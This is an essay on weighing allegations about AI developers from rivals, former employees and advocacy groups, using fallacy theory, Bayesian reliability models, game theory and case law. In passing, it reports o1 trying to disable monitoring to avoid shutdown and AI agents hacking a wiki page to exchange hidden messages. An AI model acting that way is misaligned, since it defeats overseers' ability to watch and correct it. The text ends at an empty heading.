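# How to weigh allegations about AI developers from competitors, former employees and advocacy groups

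## Who makes the allegations and what there is to weigh

An allegation about an AI developer is an unproven claim that the company did something wrong or unsafe, such as skipping a safety test, breaking a promise, taking customers' data or keeping quiet about an accident. Much of what the public hears comes from rival companies, former employees and groups that campaign for tighter regulation. All of them are interested sources, meaning that they gain or lose by whether others believe them. An interested source can still be right, and is sometimes the only source. Readers will miss true warnings if they ignore all such sources and will help spread false ones if they trust them all.

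Allegations from one week in September 2026 show how varied they can be. Forlini (2026) reported in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* that two mathematicians had accused OpenAI of combing through their user logs to steal their work on a famous unsolved problem. OpenAI denied it, but conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The same week, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, wrote that both companies were moving too fast and that neither was acting responsibly. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had a financial interest in whom people believed.

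### The accusers and the accused

A former employee can know things that no outsider knows, such as what a test showed before anyone wrote it up, who objected to a release date, and what the manager answered. That knowledge covers only one team or a few, and it ends on the day the person left. Coxon, for example, spent three years at Anthropic, but his verdict also covered OpenAI, which he had not seen as closely in those years. Some people leave angry after a dismissal or a lost argument, and others leave because they have come to think the work is dangerous. It can be hard for outsiders to tell these motives apart. Someone who is suing the company gains if the public believes the allegation, while someone who still holds equity, a share in the company's ownership, may lose money. The silence of other former colleagues proves little, since some may have signed non-disparagement agreements,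 which are contracts not to criticise the company.

Competitors have expertise because their staff run similar tests on similar models. They know how much time and money the tests take, and can tell an ordinary shortcut from a strange one. They can see inside the rival company only through people they hire from it or documents that a court makes it hand over. They stand to gain commercially, because a customer, investor or recruit whom the allegation frightens away from one developer may well go to another.

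Advocacy groups mostly work from public documents such as rules, test reports, court filings and company announcements. They often contribute by patiently comparing what a developer promised one year with what it did the next. They don't compete with the developer for customers, but they depend on funders, and a group that wants new laws can benefit from a scandal.

The accused company is also an interested source, and usually the best informed one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a request by the state's governor, observes that the leading laboratories hold the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. It gives two examples of industries that publicly played down what their own research showed. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while they privately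 funded research that reinforced the link between smoking and disease. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. An AI developer's denial may still be true, but the company's inside knowledge is a reason to believe it only if the company has been candid, which an outsider cannot assume.

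### What outsiders can read

Two kinds of document come up often in these disputes. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models and limiting their risks. It typically lists the dangers the company will test for (such as help with building weapons), the results that would count as alarming, and the safeguards the company promises to have in place if it gets such results. A system card is the developer's own published report on the tests and safeguards for a particular model.

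System cards can contain unflattering material, which critics can cite without access to anything secret. Bommasani and colleagues quote an example from the card for o1, an OpenAI model. In tests where researchers led o1 to believe that someone was monitoring its actions and that it would be shut down if it pursued its goal, it tried to deactivate the monitoring 5 per cent of the time.

Still, the company writes the rules, chooses most of the tests and decides what goes into the report. Readers of the system card cannot tell if something has been left out. Bommasani and colleagues describe the industry as systemically opaque in key areas, and say the public lacks information on subjects including safety practices and pre-release testing. The company also has discretion over whether to disclose accidents. According to Forlini, OpenAI knew that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on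 their own, had hacked a German wiki page and used it to exchange messages. It did not report the incident, and confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. SB 53, a California statute in force since January 2026, has narrowed the company's discretion somewhat by binding large developers to the frameworks they publish. Outsiders still start from what the developer has chosen to disclose or what somebody has leaked.

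### Four kinds of claim

People use the word "allegation" for claims that differ a good deal in what could show them to be true. Four invented examples, all about one imaginary developer:

- A report of fact: "They skipped the last safety test before the March release."
- A reading of a text: "By releasing the model in March, they broke their own framework."
- A judgement: "The safety culture there is careless."
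- A forecast: "Within three years they will build something they cannot control."

Checking the claim that the developer skipped a test requires a record or a witness who was in a position to know. The developer has the test logs, which would settle the matter.

To weigh an allegation that a developer broke its own framework, a reader needs the framework's text, which is public, and the facts the accuser applies it to, which may not be. Often the two sides agree on what happened and disagree about what a word means. If the framework promises testing "before deployment", for example, they may dispute whether a trial with fifty outside customers counts as deployment. A lawyer or an engineer with no inside access can argue that point as well as anyone.

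Allegations of carelessness are harder to weigh, because two honest people can agree on every incident and still disagree about whether the developer was careless. A reader can ask for the incidents and for the standard of comparison, which might be other AI companies, a hospital, or the care the speaker thinks the danger demands. Without these, the judgement mostly reflects the speaker's state of mind, which has some value if the speaker was there and knows the field.

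Readers have to judge a forecast by its reasons and by how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out, because no document in the company's files can confirm it today. Even a sound forecast does not show that anyone has already broken a rule.

Real allegations mix these kinds, and it helps to separate them. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That is a factual claim about what his colleagues think, and he is a fair witness to it because he worked among them for three years. Their belief is a forecast, and their sincerity does not make it correct. His statement that neither company acts responsibly is a judgement.

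Forlini made her own allegation that week, which can also be separated into a fact and a judgement. She compared versions of the test scores OpenAI published for its new Astra model and found that the company had changed them several times within hours of the launch announcement, in some cases raising Astra's scores and lowering those of Anthropic's models. OpenAI confirmed that it was changing the scores, called the process routine and noted that some of Astra's had got worse. Both sides therefore agree that the scores changed, but whether this was "benchmaxxing", as Forlini called it, is a matter of judgement that OpenAI's confirmation doesn't settle.

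### Where motive counts

A quick way to answer an allegation is to point to the person who made it. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* describes a senator who makes a charge about who is responsible for a crisis, which the president dismisses as "politically motivated". Logicians call this an ad hominem argument, one directed at the person, and a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source instead of by what supports it.

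Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why it is usually a mistake to judge a claim by its origins. Whether the cat is on the mat depends on the cat and the mat, not on who believes it or why. If a politician adopts a position on gun control because a study predicted that she would otherwise lose the election, it does not follow that the position is wrong. If the position had cost her donations, one might admire her courage, but the position would be no more correct. Similarly, when a researcher gives up a good salary to speak out, the sacrifice is evidence that she means what she says, but she may still be mistaken.

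The origin of a belief does sometimes matter, though, and Klement explains when. If the best explanation for someone's belief is that they saw the thing happen, the belief is evidence that it did. Suppose an engineer on the testing team says the company skipped a test, and the likeliest reason she believes this is that she was there. A motive weakens this inference by offering another explanation. She may resent her dismissal and have talked herself into the belief, or she may be lying, though Klement discusses only sincere beliefs. If resentment would have led her to make the accusation whether or not the company skipped the test, her accusation is very little evidence that it did. Probability theory expresses this as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the accusation is if the charge is true than if it is false.

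Showing that a source is unreliable at most removes support for its claim. It doesn't show that the claim is false. Klement points out that a process that produces beliefs at random is unreliable, but its beliefs can still be true. A toy fortune-telling ball, for example, gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time. To conclude from the source that a claim is false, one would have to show that the source is wrong much more often than right, and few people who dismiss a rival's complaint have shown that.

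Douglas Walton, a philosopher who wrote extensively on fallacies, thought that attacks on the person are often fair. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) gives the example of cross-examination, where a lawyer may properly attack a witness's credibility because the court is relying on the witness to be truthful. He asks three questions about such an attack: how good the evidence for it is, whether character matters in this kind of exchange, and whether the critic concludes that the claim must be rejected altogether or only that this person's support for it should weigh less among the rest of the evidence. Suppose a developer answers the engineer with "She is bitter because we dismissed her." If she is bitter, and the public has only her word, the reply is a reason to give her word less weight, but it is no reason to think that the test took place, which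 the company could show only by producing the test.

Competitors are also open to a slightly different charge, hypocrisy. In Walton's example, a parent who smokes tells a child not to, and the child answers that the parent smokes too. The child may fairly doubt the parent's sincerity but would be wrong to reject the argument, because the medical evidence against smoking is the same whoever presents it. Similarly, when a developer accuses a rival of rushing a release while rushing its own, people may fairly doubt its sincerity but would be wrong to dismiss the accusation for that reason.

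How much a source's motives matter depends on whether the source is offering testimony or an argument. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* notes that a liar's argument may be perfectly valid even though the liar's testimony deserves little credit. It adds that the origin of a premise can matter where the origin of the reasoning does not. Suppose an advocacy group writes that a company's framework requires a certain test, that according to an unnamed employee the company released the model without it, and that the company therefore broke its framework. Anyone can look up the requirement and follow the inference. But readers have to trust the employee's claim that the company skipped the test, so it is fair to consider his motives and those of the group that chose to believe him.

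A company's claims, too, may be sound even when they serve its interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies find that pollution from their factories is within the law. The same is true of a developer's system card, although outsiders often cannot repeat the tests.

A reader who cannot follow a technical argument has to take it on trust, much like testimony. Genuine documents can also mislead if the person showing them has held back others that would weaken the case, which is called selective disclosure. For example, a grudge can affect which authentic emails someone releases to the public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point from Oswald and Herman, who argue that some bad arguments are appealing because the speaker knows more than the listener and presents only what helps.

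Readers have trouble applying any of this evenly. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), a blog post, notes how easily people switch between trusting the most affected party less because it is biased and trusting it more because it is better informed. Both descriptions fit a former employee, and they also fit the company. According to the post, most people will probably choose whichever suits their side. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. At the extreme, the attack keeps the accuser from being heard at all. Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, analyses this tactic as a way of silencing an opponent. An example would be "Nothing a competitor says about safety is worth hearing", which would shut out some of the few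 people able to spot a technical fault.

How much weight a reader should give an allegation depends on the source's motives, the documents behind the claim, corroboration and expertise. Corroboration is support from a second source, and it is worth most when neither source got the claim from the other or from a common origin. Three newspapers that quote the same former employee count as one source. Expertise matters because an accuser may report an event accurately but misunderstand it. An engineer may be right that a company skipped a test but wrong to think this dangerous, if another test already covered the same risk, and only someone who knows the tests can tell.

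## What theory says about testimony and documents from interested parties

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability for changing a belief when new evidence arrives. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a prior probability of 20 per cent means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

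### One charge and several accusers

This example uses an imaginary developer and made-up figures to show how evidence combines. A reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer skipped a safety test before its March release. Someone then accuses the developer of skipping it.

The accuser is an engineer with nothing to gain. Speaking up is a nuisance, so people like her do it in only 50 per cent of cases where the charge is true. They also do it in 2 per cent of cases where it is false, perhaps because they misread a schedule. The likelihood ratio is therefore 50 divided by 2, or 25. That raises the odds from 0.25 to 6.25, a probability of 86 per cent.

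The accuser could instead be a dismissed manager who is suing the company. People in his position make such an accusation in 80 per cent of cases where it is true and 20 per cent of cases where it is false. The ratio is 4, so the odds rise to 1 and the reader ends at 50 per cent. The manager's accusation is much weaker evidence than the engineer's, but a reader who ignored it would have stayed at 20 per cent.

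A second dismissed manager then says the same. If she saw the test schedule herself and has not spoken to him, her statement multiplies the odds by 4 again and the probability rises to 80 per cent. If she is only repeating what he told her, she would say it whether or not the company skipped the test, so her ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

Finally, suppose the reader has, instead of a second manager's word, an email in which the head of testing agrees to drop the test. If such an email would surface in 60 per cent of cases where the allegation is true and 1 per cent of cases where it is false, its likelihood ratio is 60. Together with the first manager's word, it raises the reader's confidence in the allegation to 98 per cent.

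| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the company skipped the test |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 20% |
| The engineer's word | 25 | 86% |
| One dismissed manager's word | 4 | 50% |
| Two dismissed managers, independent | 4 × 4 | 80% |
| Two dismissed managers, one repeating the other | 4 × 1 | 50% |
| One dismissed manager and the email | 4 × 60 | 98% |

The manager is more likely than the engineer to make the accusation if it is true, which by itself would make his accusation stronger evidence than hers. If he accused in 80 per cent of true cases and only 2 per cent of false ones, his likelihood ratio would be 40, and the reader would end up 91 per cent confident that the charge was true. His accusation is weak evidence because he would also make it in 20 per cent of false cases. An accuser's motive weakens an accusation only to the extent that it makes the accusation more likely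 when the claim is false.

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, measure a source's reliability similarly. They divide the chance of a report when the claim is false by the chance when it is true, then subtract the result from one. The engineer scores 0.96 and the manager 0.75. A source who never makes a false report scores 1, even if she often keeps quiet about true things.

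Asking what would have stopped a false accusation is more useful than asking whether the accuser dislikes the company. A rival may have a strong motive and still make few false accusations if its lawyers check every line, or if it knows the developer could quickly disprove the charge by publishing a log.

The result also depends on the reader's prior. The manager's word raises a prior of 5 per cent to only 17 per cent, but it raises a prior of 50 per cent to 80 per cent. Two people who agree entirely about the manager can therefore still disagree about the company.

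### When nobody knows how reliable the accuser is

Readers seldom have a record from which to work out how often someone like the manager makes false accusations. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), built models for judging sources of uncertain reliability, and Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain and test the best known of them. In this model a source is either perfectly reliable or pays no attention to the truth. Call the reader's probability that the source is reliable *r*, and the chance that an unreliable source would make the accusation anyway *a*. Then:

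*likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r) × a) ÷ ((1 − r) × a)*

In a simple model, a source is reliable with probability *r*. A reliable source makes an allegation only if it is true, and always does so then, while an unreliable source makes it with probability *a* whether or not it is true. If *r* and *a* are both one half, the source is three times as likely to make the allegation if it is true as if it is false, so the allegation raises a prior probability of 20 per cent to 43 per cent.

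Motive can enter this model through *a*. An unreliable accuser eager to attack the company might have an *a* of 0.9, which brings the ratio down to about 2 and the result to 35 per cent. If even an unreliable person in that position would rarely accuse anyone, *a* might be 0.1, giving a ratio of 11 and a result of 73 per cent.

The same report should also change how far the reader trusts the source. In the example with both values at one half, hearing the unlikely charge lowers the probability that the accuser is reliable from 50 to 29 per cent, even though it makes the charge itself more probable. If a second independent accuser then makes the same charge, the probability of the charge rises to 69 per cent and trust in the original accuser recovers to 46 per cent. A third raises these figures to 87 and 58 per cent, leaving the original accuser more trusted than at the start. McGrew (2025),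 in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, describes this as agreement "giving back" the credibility that a witness lost. A lone early accuser with a surprising story may therefore deserve some distrust at first and more trust later if independent accusers agree.

Merdes and colleagues accept that real sources do not answer at random, but they defend the assumption that unreliable sources do as a minimal picture for a reader who knows almost nothing about the source. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) proposes instead that unreliable sources are systematically biased. This seems closer to a dismissed manager or a campaigner, since someone with a grudge does not decide at random whether to criticise the company.

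A rival model by Erik Olsson, which Merdes and colleagues compare with the first, also allows for sources who are wrong more often than right. This creates a different problem, because a reader who thinks that critics of a company usually lie will treat a new accusation as evidence that the company is innocent, while one who trusts them will treat it as evidence of guilt, and both will be following Bayes' rule correctly. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that the reader's starting assumptions can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim, and they conclude that neither model solves the problem of building trust in a source from nothing.

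### What makes two accusers independent

The calculation with two managers multiplied their ratios, which is valid only if the managers are independent. Bovens and Hartmann define independent sources as people who learn what they report only by observing the facts they report on. In their detective story, one witness says the murderer wore a butler's jacket, a second that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The three accounts fit together well, but they lose their force if the witnesses conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest from it.

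When witnesses guess the same thing from the same evidence, it is harder to spot than when they confer, because they may never have met. Three former employees might all say that the company cancelled a test, that managers overruled the safety team, and that the sales department set the launch date. If each of them inferred this from the same angry message in a chat channel, their three accounts rest on one observation. Circular reporting, in which one claim looks like several because others repeat it, has the same effect, and the people repeating the claim may honestly believe they are confirming it.

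Formally, two accusations are independent if, for a reader who already knew the truth, learning of one would not change the probability of the other. Suppose two managers could accuse a company of skipping a test, and the reader knew for certain that the company ran it. If learning that one manager had made the accusation would still make the same accusation from the other more likely, the two are not independent.

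Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, study the intermediate case of sources who do not confer but share a background. Several doctors may examine a patient separately and agree on a diagnosis, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they all attended the same poor course. Similarly, the same executive might have dismissed the two managers on the same day, and they might share a lawyer. Suppose that after the first makes a false accusation, the chance that the second would make one too is 50 per cent instead of 20, while her chance of making a true one stays at 80. Her ratio then falls from 4 to 1.6, and the two accusations together raise the reader's confidence to 62 per cent instead of 80.

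When accusers share a bias, additional accusers can add almost no evidence. If there is an even chance that three accusers are all reliable and an even chance that they all share a bias that guarantees an accusation, the likelihood ratio for the three accusations together is 2, the same as for one alone. If each accuser independently had an even chance of having that bias, the ratio would be 8.

Agreement on a particular detail can be much stronger evidence than agreement on the general charge. Suppose the developer has 20 tests and both managers name the same one as skipped. If the charge is false and the managers have not compared notes, the second has a 20 per cent chance of making the accusation and then a one in 20 chance of naming the same test, or 1 per cent overall. If the charge is true and managers who make it know which test was skipped, the chance is still 80 per cent. The ratio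 is now 80, and the reader ends up 99 per cent confident in the charge. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, calls such reasoning "too odd not to be true", meaning that an initially less plausible report from several independent witnesses may earn more confidence than a more plausible one. The reasoning fails if both managers could have read the detail in a newspaper.

### Sacrifices, admissions, denials and silence

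A costly signal is a sacrifice that a person would be unlikely to make unless they believed what they were saying, such as giving up shares in order to speak. Its value as evidence depends on why false accusations occur. Suppose that of the manager's 20 per cent, 15 points come from people who lie and 5 from people who are honestly mistaken. Suppose also that speaking up now costs a large sum, so that only half of the sincere people, whether right or mistaken, and one liar in 15 still do it. True accusations fall from 80 to 40 per cent and false ones from 20 to 3.5 per cent. The ratio rises from 4 to about 11, and hearing the accusation now raises the reader's estimate that it is true from 20 per cent to 74.

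If the sacrifice deterred every liar, the ratio would be 16 and the reader's confidence would reach 80 per cent. Honest mistakes would remain, so a larger sacrifice would raise that figure only if it also made people check their facts more carefully. The sacrifice also has to be real. Someone who gives up shares but takes a better-paid job with a competitor may have lost nothing overall.

A statement against interest harms the person who makes it, so few people make one falsely. The dismissed manager might say that he approved the release without the test. If people in his position would say this in 30 per cent of cases where it is true and 0.5 per cent of cases where it is false, the ratio is 60, the same as for the email. The same applies to statements by the accused company. In the dispute with the two mathematicians, OpenAI's concession that it could not rule out some use of their data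 deserves more weight than its denial of the wider charge, although the concession covers only part of what they alleged.

A source's interests can be hard to identify. A developer that calls its own model dangerously capable may alarm regulators but impress investors. A company may also admit a small lapse, hoping to end an inquiry into a larger one.

Most accused companies issue a denial whether or not the charge is true, so a bare denial is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose guilty companies deny such charges 90 per cent of the time and innocent ones 98 per cent. A reader who thought the charge 50 per cent likely to be true would lower that estimate only to 48 per cent after a denial. Silence is more informative, because a guilty company is five times as likely as an innocent one not to deny the charge, which would raise the same reader's estimate to 83 per cent. But silence from a company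 that never comments on lawsuits is not evidence of guilt, because it would stay silent in either case.

A denial is much stronger evidence if a guilty company could not easily make it. Suppose the company publishes a dated log of the supposedly missing test. If 60 per cent of innocent companies could and would publish such a log, and only 2 per cent of guilty ones would successfully forge one, the probability of guilt falls from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent.

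How much the silence of other witnesses counts against an allegation depends on how free they were to speak. In the earlier example, the disinterested engineer's word alone raised the probability that her allegation was true to 86 per cent. Suppose two colleagues knew as much as she did and said nothing. If each would have spoken in 50 per cent of true cases and 2 per cent of false ones, independently of the other, their silence lowers the probability to 62 per cent. But if both had signed non-disparagement agreements and would have spoken in only 5 per cent of true cases and almost no false ones, the probability falls only to about 85 per cent.

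### When talk costs nothing

Probability theory treats an accuser's habits as fixed. But accusers also choose their words based on how they expect readers to react, and game theory, the study of strategic choice, covers this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this research into models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, and models of cheap talk, in which they can say anything without penalty and no one can check it.

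Crawford and Sobel (1982) gave the standard analysis of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a former employee knows how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and readers initially consider every value equally likely. He wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the true one, and he minds more the further their belief is from that figure. If readers took his number at face value, he would add 10. Knowing this, they would subtract 10, which would give him reason to add still more, so no exact number he gives can be credible.

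Someone who wants readers to think a danger is 10 points higher than it is, on a scale of 0 to 100, has a reason to exaggerate an exact figure, but he can still report a rough level honestly. Suppose he says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. Readers who hear "low" will guess 15, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "high" will guess 65. If the true figure is exactly 30, he wants them to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so neither word suits him better. Below 30 he prefers "low" and above it he prefers "high", so he has no reason to misreport.

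If he wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, he could credibly use three categories, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If he wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, his statements would carry no information. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that the reader can learn more from talk when the two parties' interests are closer.

Many allegations about AI developers are cheap talk in this sense, such as "The culture is reckless" or "Management doesn't care". At best they place a company in a broad category, and adding a precise figure makes them no more informative if nobody can check it. An accuser who always wants to cause as much alarm as possible may still provide useful information about which of two faults is worse, because stressing one draws attention away from the other.

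### Genuine evidence that somebody has chosen

Documents that nobody can forge fall under the other group of models. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who show only what suits them. In their persuasion game, an interested party may withhold evidence but not falsify it.

A sceptical reader can learn the truth even from a party that publishes only favourable evidence. Suppose a developer has the results of 20 safety reviews and wants to look safe, and the reader knows both facts. If the company publishes 17 passes, the reader infers that it had no eighteenth to publish and counts the other three as failures, so the company gains nothing by hiding them. If it published nothing, the reader would assume that it had failed every review, so even a company with a single pass has a reason to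 publish it. Economists call this process unravelling. It needs only one interested party, but the reader must know what evidence exists and what the company wants.

Competition between interested parties can help a reader who lacks that suspicion or knowledge. If the developer and its accuser both hold all 20 reviews and want opposite verdicts, the developer will publish the passes and the accuser the failures, so even a trusting reader will see all 20. Milgrom and Roberts find that this works when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

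Competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out the truth when the reader is naive or poorly informed. Two rival developers may attack each other and still agree to say nothing about a weakness that both their models share. In some settings, neither competition nor the reader's scepticism is enough alone, but the two together are. Both are often weak in disputes about AI developers, because the public does not know how many reviews there were and the accuser has far fewer files than the company.

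It also matters whether either side can lie. Vaccari (2023) studies two equally informed parties with conflicting interests who can misreport but face consequences for it. When the consequences are severe enough to deter lying, the reader can rely on what the parties report. When they are milder, a side with enough at stake may lie anyway, and the presence of an opponent no longer guarantees the truth.

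The number of documents an accuser has seen can matter more than the number they publish. Suppose a former employee publishes three failed safety reviews from a developer that carried out 20. All three are genuine, and he would have published every failure he found.

If he saw all 20, the other 17 must have been passes, so the failure rate is 15 per cent. A reader who knows what he saw can work out the full results despite his selection.

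If he saw only five, two were passes and nobody outside the company knows the results of the other 15. The total number of failures could be anything from three to 18. If the five were a random sample, and the reader started with no view about the failure rate, the best estimate would be about 12 failures in 20. But the sample may not be random. An employee whose job was to repair troubled projects would have seen a disproportionate share of failures.

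Often the reader does not know whether the accuser saw five or 20. If both seem equally likely beforehand, the reader's estimate comes out at about ten failures. An accuser who saw all 20 gains from being vague, because vagueness raises the estimate from three to ten. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses situations where the reader is unsure what the other party knows, and finds that full disclosure can break down. A suspicious reader could respond by assuming that any accuser who does not say how much he saw has seen everything. That would be unfair to an accuser who saw only five, who could easily prove that he had those documents but would find it very hard to prove that he never had the rest.

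Companies also select which evidence to present. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. Even if the chart is accurate, the buyer should wonder which comparisons it leaves out. *Strategic Argumentation* gives examples closer to public debate: a scholar who would never invent a result but presents results selectively, a journalist who omits unfavourable facts about a preferred candidate, and a lobbyist who hides an unwelcome analysis. Readers have the same reason to ask how many tests the company ran when a system card reports ten good results as when the accuser reports three bad ones.

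Someone who gathers evidence in private can also choose when to stop looking. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) shows that a reader should then be as sceptical as the evidence allows. In the paper's example, the most a person can prove is that a claim has at least an even chance of being true. The reader should treat the chance as exactly even, because the person had no reason to dig further once the evidence reached that level. Similarly, if an accuser's leaked memo shows that managers discussed skipping a test, readers should accept that they discussed it but should not credit the accuser with a stronger case than he made.

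Escudé adds that people known to be able to prove good news can no longer expect to be believed when they claim to know nothing. "We have no evidence of a problem" is weak reassurance from a developer that could easily have run a test.

### Accusers moved by conviction

All these models assume that the accuser and the reader want different things. Many critics of AI developers want the same thing as the reader, safe systems, and differ only in how dangerous they think current systems are. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, model an adviser of this kind. The adviser and the decision-maker both want the decision that fits the facts, but they start with different beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. The adviser can put effort into looking for evidence, and can disclose or withhold what he finds but cannot falsify it.

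Evidence narrows the gap between a reader's beliefs and an accuser's without closing it. Suppose the reader rates the danger of a model at 20 on a scale of 100, the accuser rates it at 60, and a test result then points to 30. If the result deserves as much weight as their prior opinions, the reader moves to 25 and the accuser to 45, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. If the result deserves nine-tenths of the weight, they move to 29 and 33. When the evidence is weaker, they disagree more after seeing it, and the accuser has more reason to be selective.

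Che and Kartik find that an adviser who disagrees more strongly with the reader works harder to find evidence but passes on less of what he finds. He works harder partly because he expects the evidence to persuade the reader, and partly because he knows that if he presents none, the reader will suspect him of hiding evidence against his own view. The reader should be more suspicious when the adviser is more likely to have evidence. If a campaign group has spent a year examining a developer's cybersecurity and publishes nothing about it, its silence counts in the developer's favour.

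An adviser moved by conviction withholds evidence that is somewhat more reassuring than the reader expected, because he thinks it would lead the reader to the wrong decision. He shares evidence that is reassuring enough to change his own mind, because he wants the reader to make the right decision. An accuser who simply profits from alarm would hide both kinds of evidence.

A source can also have both a financial stake and a sincere belief. Che and Kartik find that an adviser who differs from the reader only in what he wants has no incentive to persuade, because he does not expect the evidence to favour him. An adviser who holds a different opinion from the reader does have that incentive, and a personal stake on the same side makes him search harder for evidence. A former researcher who believes that a company is dangerous and also works for its competitor may therefore bring the most thorough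 evidence, but readers have more reason to ask what he left out.

In their model, readers do better with an adviser who disagrees with them at least a little than with one who shares their opinion. This result depends on the reader knowing where the adviser stands. Someone who poses as neutral while holding a strong view benefits from selective disclosure without facing the suspicion it should raise.

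### What to ask of a document

The email in the opening example had a ratio of 60 because such an email would rarely surface if the company had run the test. Four questions help decide whether a real document should get a ratio near 60.

The first question is whether the email is authentic. Suppose the only copy comes from the manager who is suing, and this raises the chance of seeing such an email in a false case from 1 per cent to 5. The likelihood ratio drops to 12, and the probability that the allegation is true, given both the manager's testimony and the email, is 92 per cent instead of 98. A copy from somebody else's files would recover much of that loss. The company's reaction is also informative, because the company holds the originals and could usually expose a forgery. If it attacks the manager's character and says nothing about the email, the email is probably real.

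A genuine email may still be incomplete. The next message in the thread might read "We ran it on Thursday after all". Readers can ask for the whole thread and, as the example of the 20 reviews suggests, for what else the accuser had access to. They can ask the same of a company that answers a leak with a single extract favorable to itself.

The date of a document also matters. A later dismissal, lawsuit or newspaper story cannot have shaped a note written on the day of a meeting. A memorandum that a manager wrote after hiring a lawyer is closer to written testimony.

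The last question is who wrote the document and for whom. When the head of testing writes to a colleague that they will drop the test, she is in a position to know and is admitting something that could harm her. If the manager emailed the same allegation to himself, the email would show what he believed or wanted to record, but it would not be independent of his testimony. A company's minutes can be just as self-serving if their author expected a regulator to read them.

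### Why courts may prefer documents to memory

English judges have argued at length about how to weigh documents against recollection. The usual starting point is the commercial case *Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another*. In a passage of the judgment titled *Evidence based on recollection*, Leggatt (2013) wrote that the legal system had not sufficiently absorbed a century of psychological research on memory. People believe their own and others' memories are more reliable than they are.

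Baker (2021) recounts that the judge in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* thought preparing for a trial makes a witness's memory less reliable. A witness gives a statement, often long after the events, and it may go through several drafts. Months later, the witness rereads the statement and the documents before giving evidence. By then the witness's memory is based increasingly on this material, true or false, and less on the original experience. 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* quotes this passage at length. The judge concluded that in a commercial trial a judge should place "little if any reliance" on recollections of meetings and conversations, and should base findings on documents and on known or probable facts.

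Honest witnesses can also have a high rate of false reports, which lowers the likelihood ratio of their testimony. A former employee who has described a meeting to a lawyer, a journalist and a parliamentary committee may remember the description better than the meeting. The company's executives go through similar preparation, so their confident recollections deserve the same caution.

Other judges have resisted turning this into a rule. *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2019) reports Judge Gore's objections that the passage is not a statement of legal principle, that the judge in Gestmin had evaluated no expert evidence or professional literature on memory, and that Gestmin was a commercial case. He also warned that the approach seemed to gain authority with each judge who relied on it. As with repeated accusations, later judgments that merely cite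 Gestmin add no independent support for its account of memory. Some judges have since sought scientific help. The judge who gave the lecture *Judging Truth from Memory* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2023) had two professors check his description of the science.

The objection about commercial cases matters because commercial disputes tend to leave many written records, though other disputes can too. In a case that Francis (2020) decided, witnesses signed statements in 2019 about events from as far back as 2006, and the parties produced more than 1,500 pages of documents from the time. But when the dispute is about a remark in a corridor or an instruction over the telephone, there may be nothing to check the witness's memory against.

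Memory research can also give reason to doubt documents. Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* describes a case in which two clearly honest witnesses disagreed about what one of them had said at a meeting eight years earlier. One had written a note within a day of the meeting. The judge had to consider how memory research affected the note, since someone who misunderstands a remark when hearing it may write down the misunderstanding that evening.

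Courts also have powers that a reader following a dispute about an AI developer lacks. A judge can order a party to hand over its files, and a lawyer can ask the person who wrote an email what it meant. 33 Bedford Row notes that a judge may also be able to draw conclusions from a missing document. Staff who expect a lawsuit may avoid putting awkward decisions in writing, so disbelieving every accuser who lacks documents would favour the companies that keep the fewest.

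## Experiments on how people discount for motive and expertise

A reader who knew an accuser's likelihood ratio could calculate how far to discount an accusation, but in practice people judge by feel. Psychologists have tested how well they do it, using topics such as used cars, foot powder and the Japanese economy rather than AI developers. The results can show which mistakes people tend to make about sources, but not how often critics of AI companies are right.

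### Speakers who argue against their own interest

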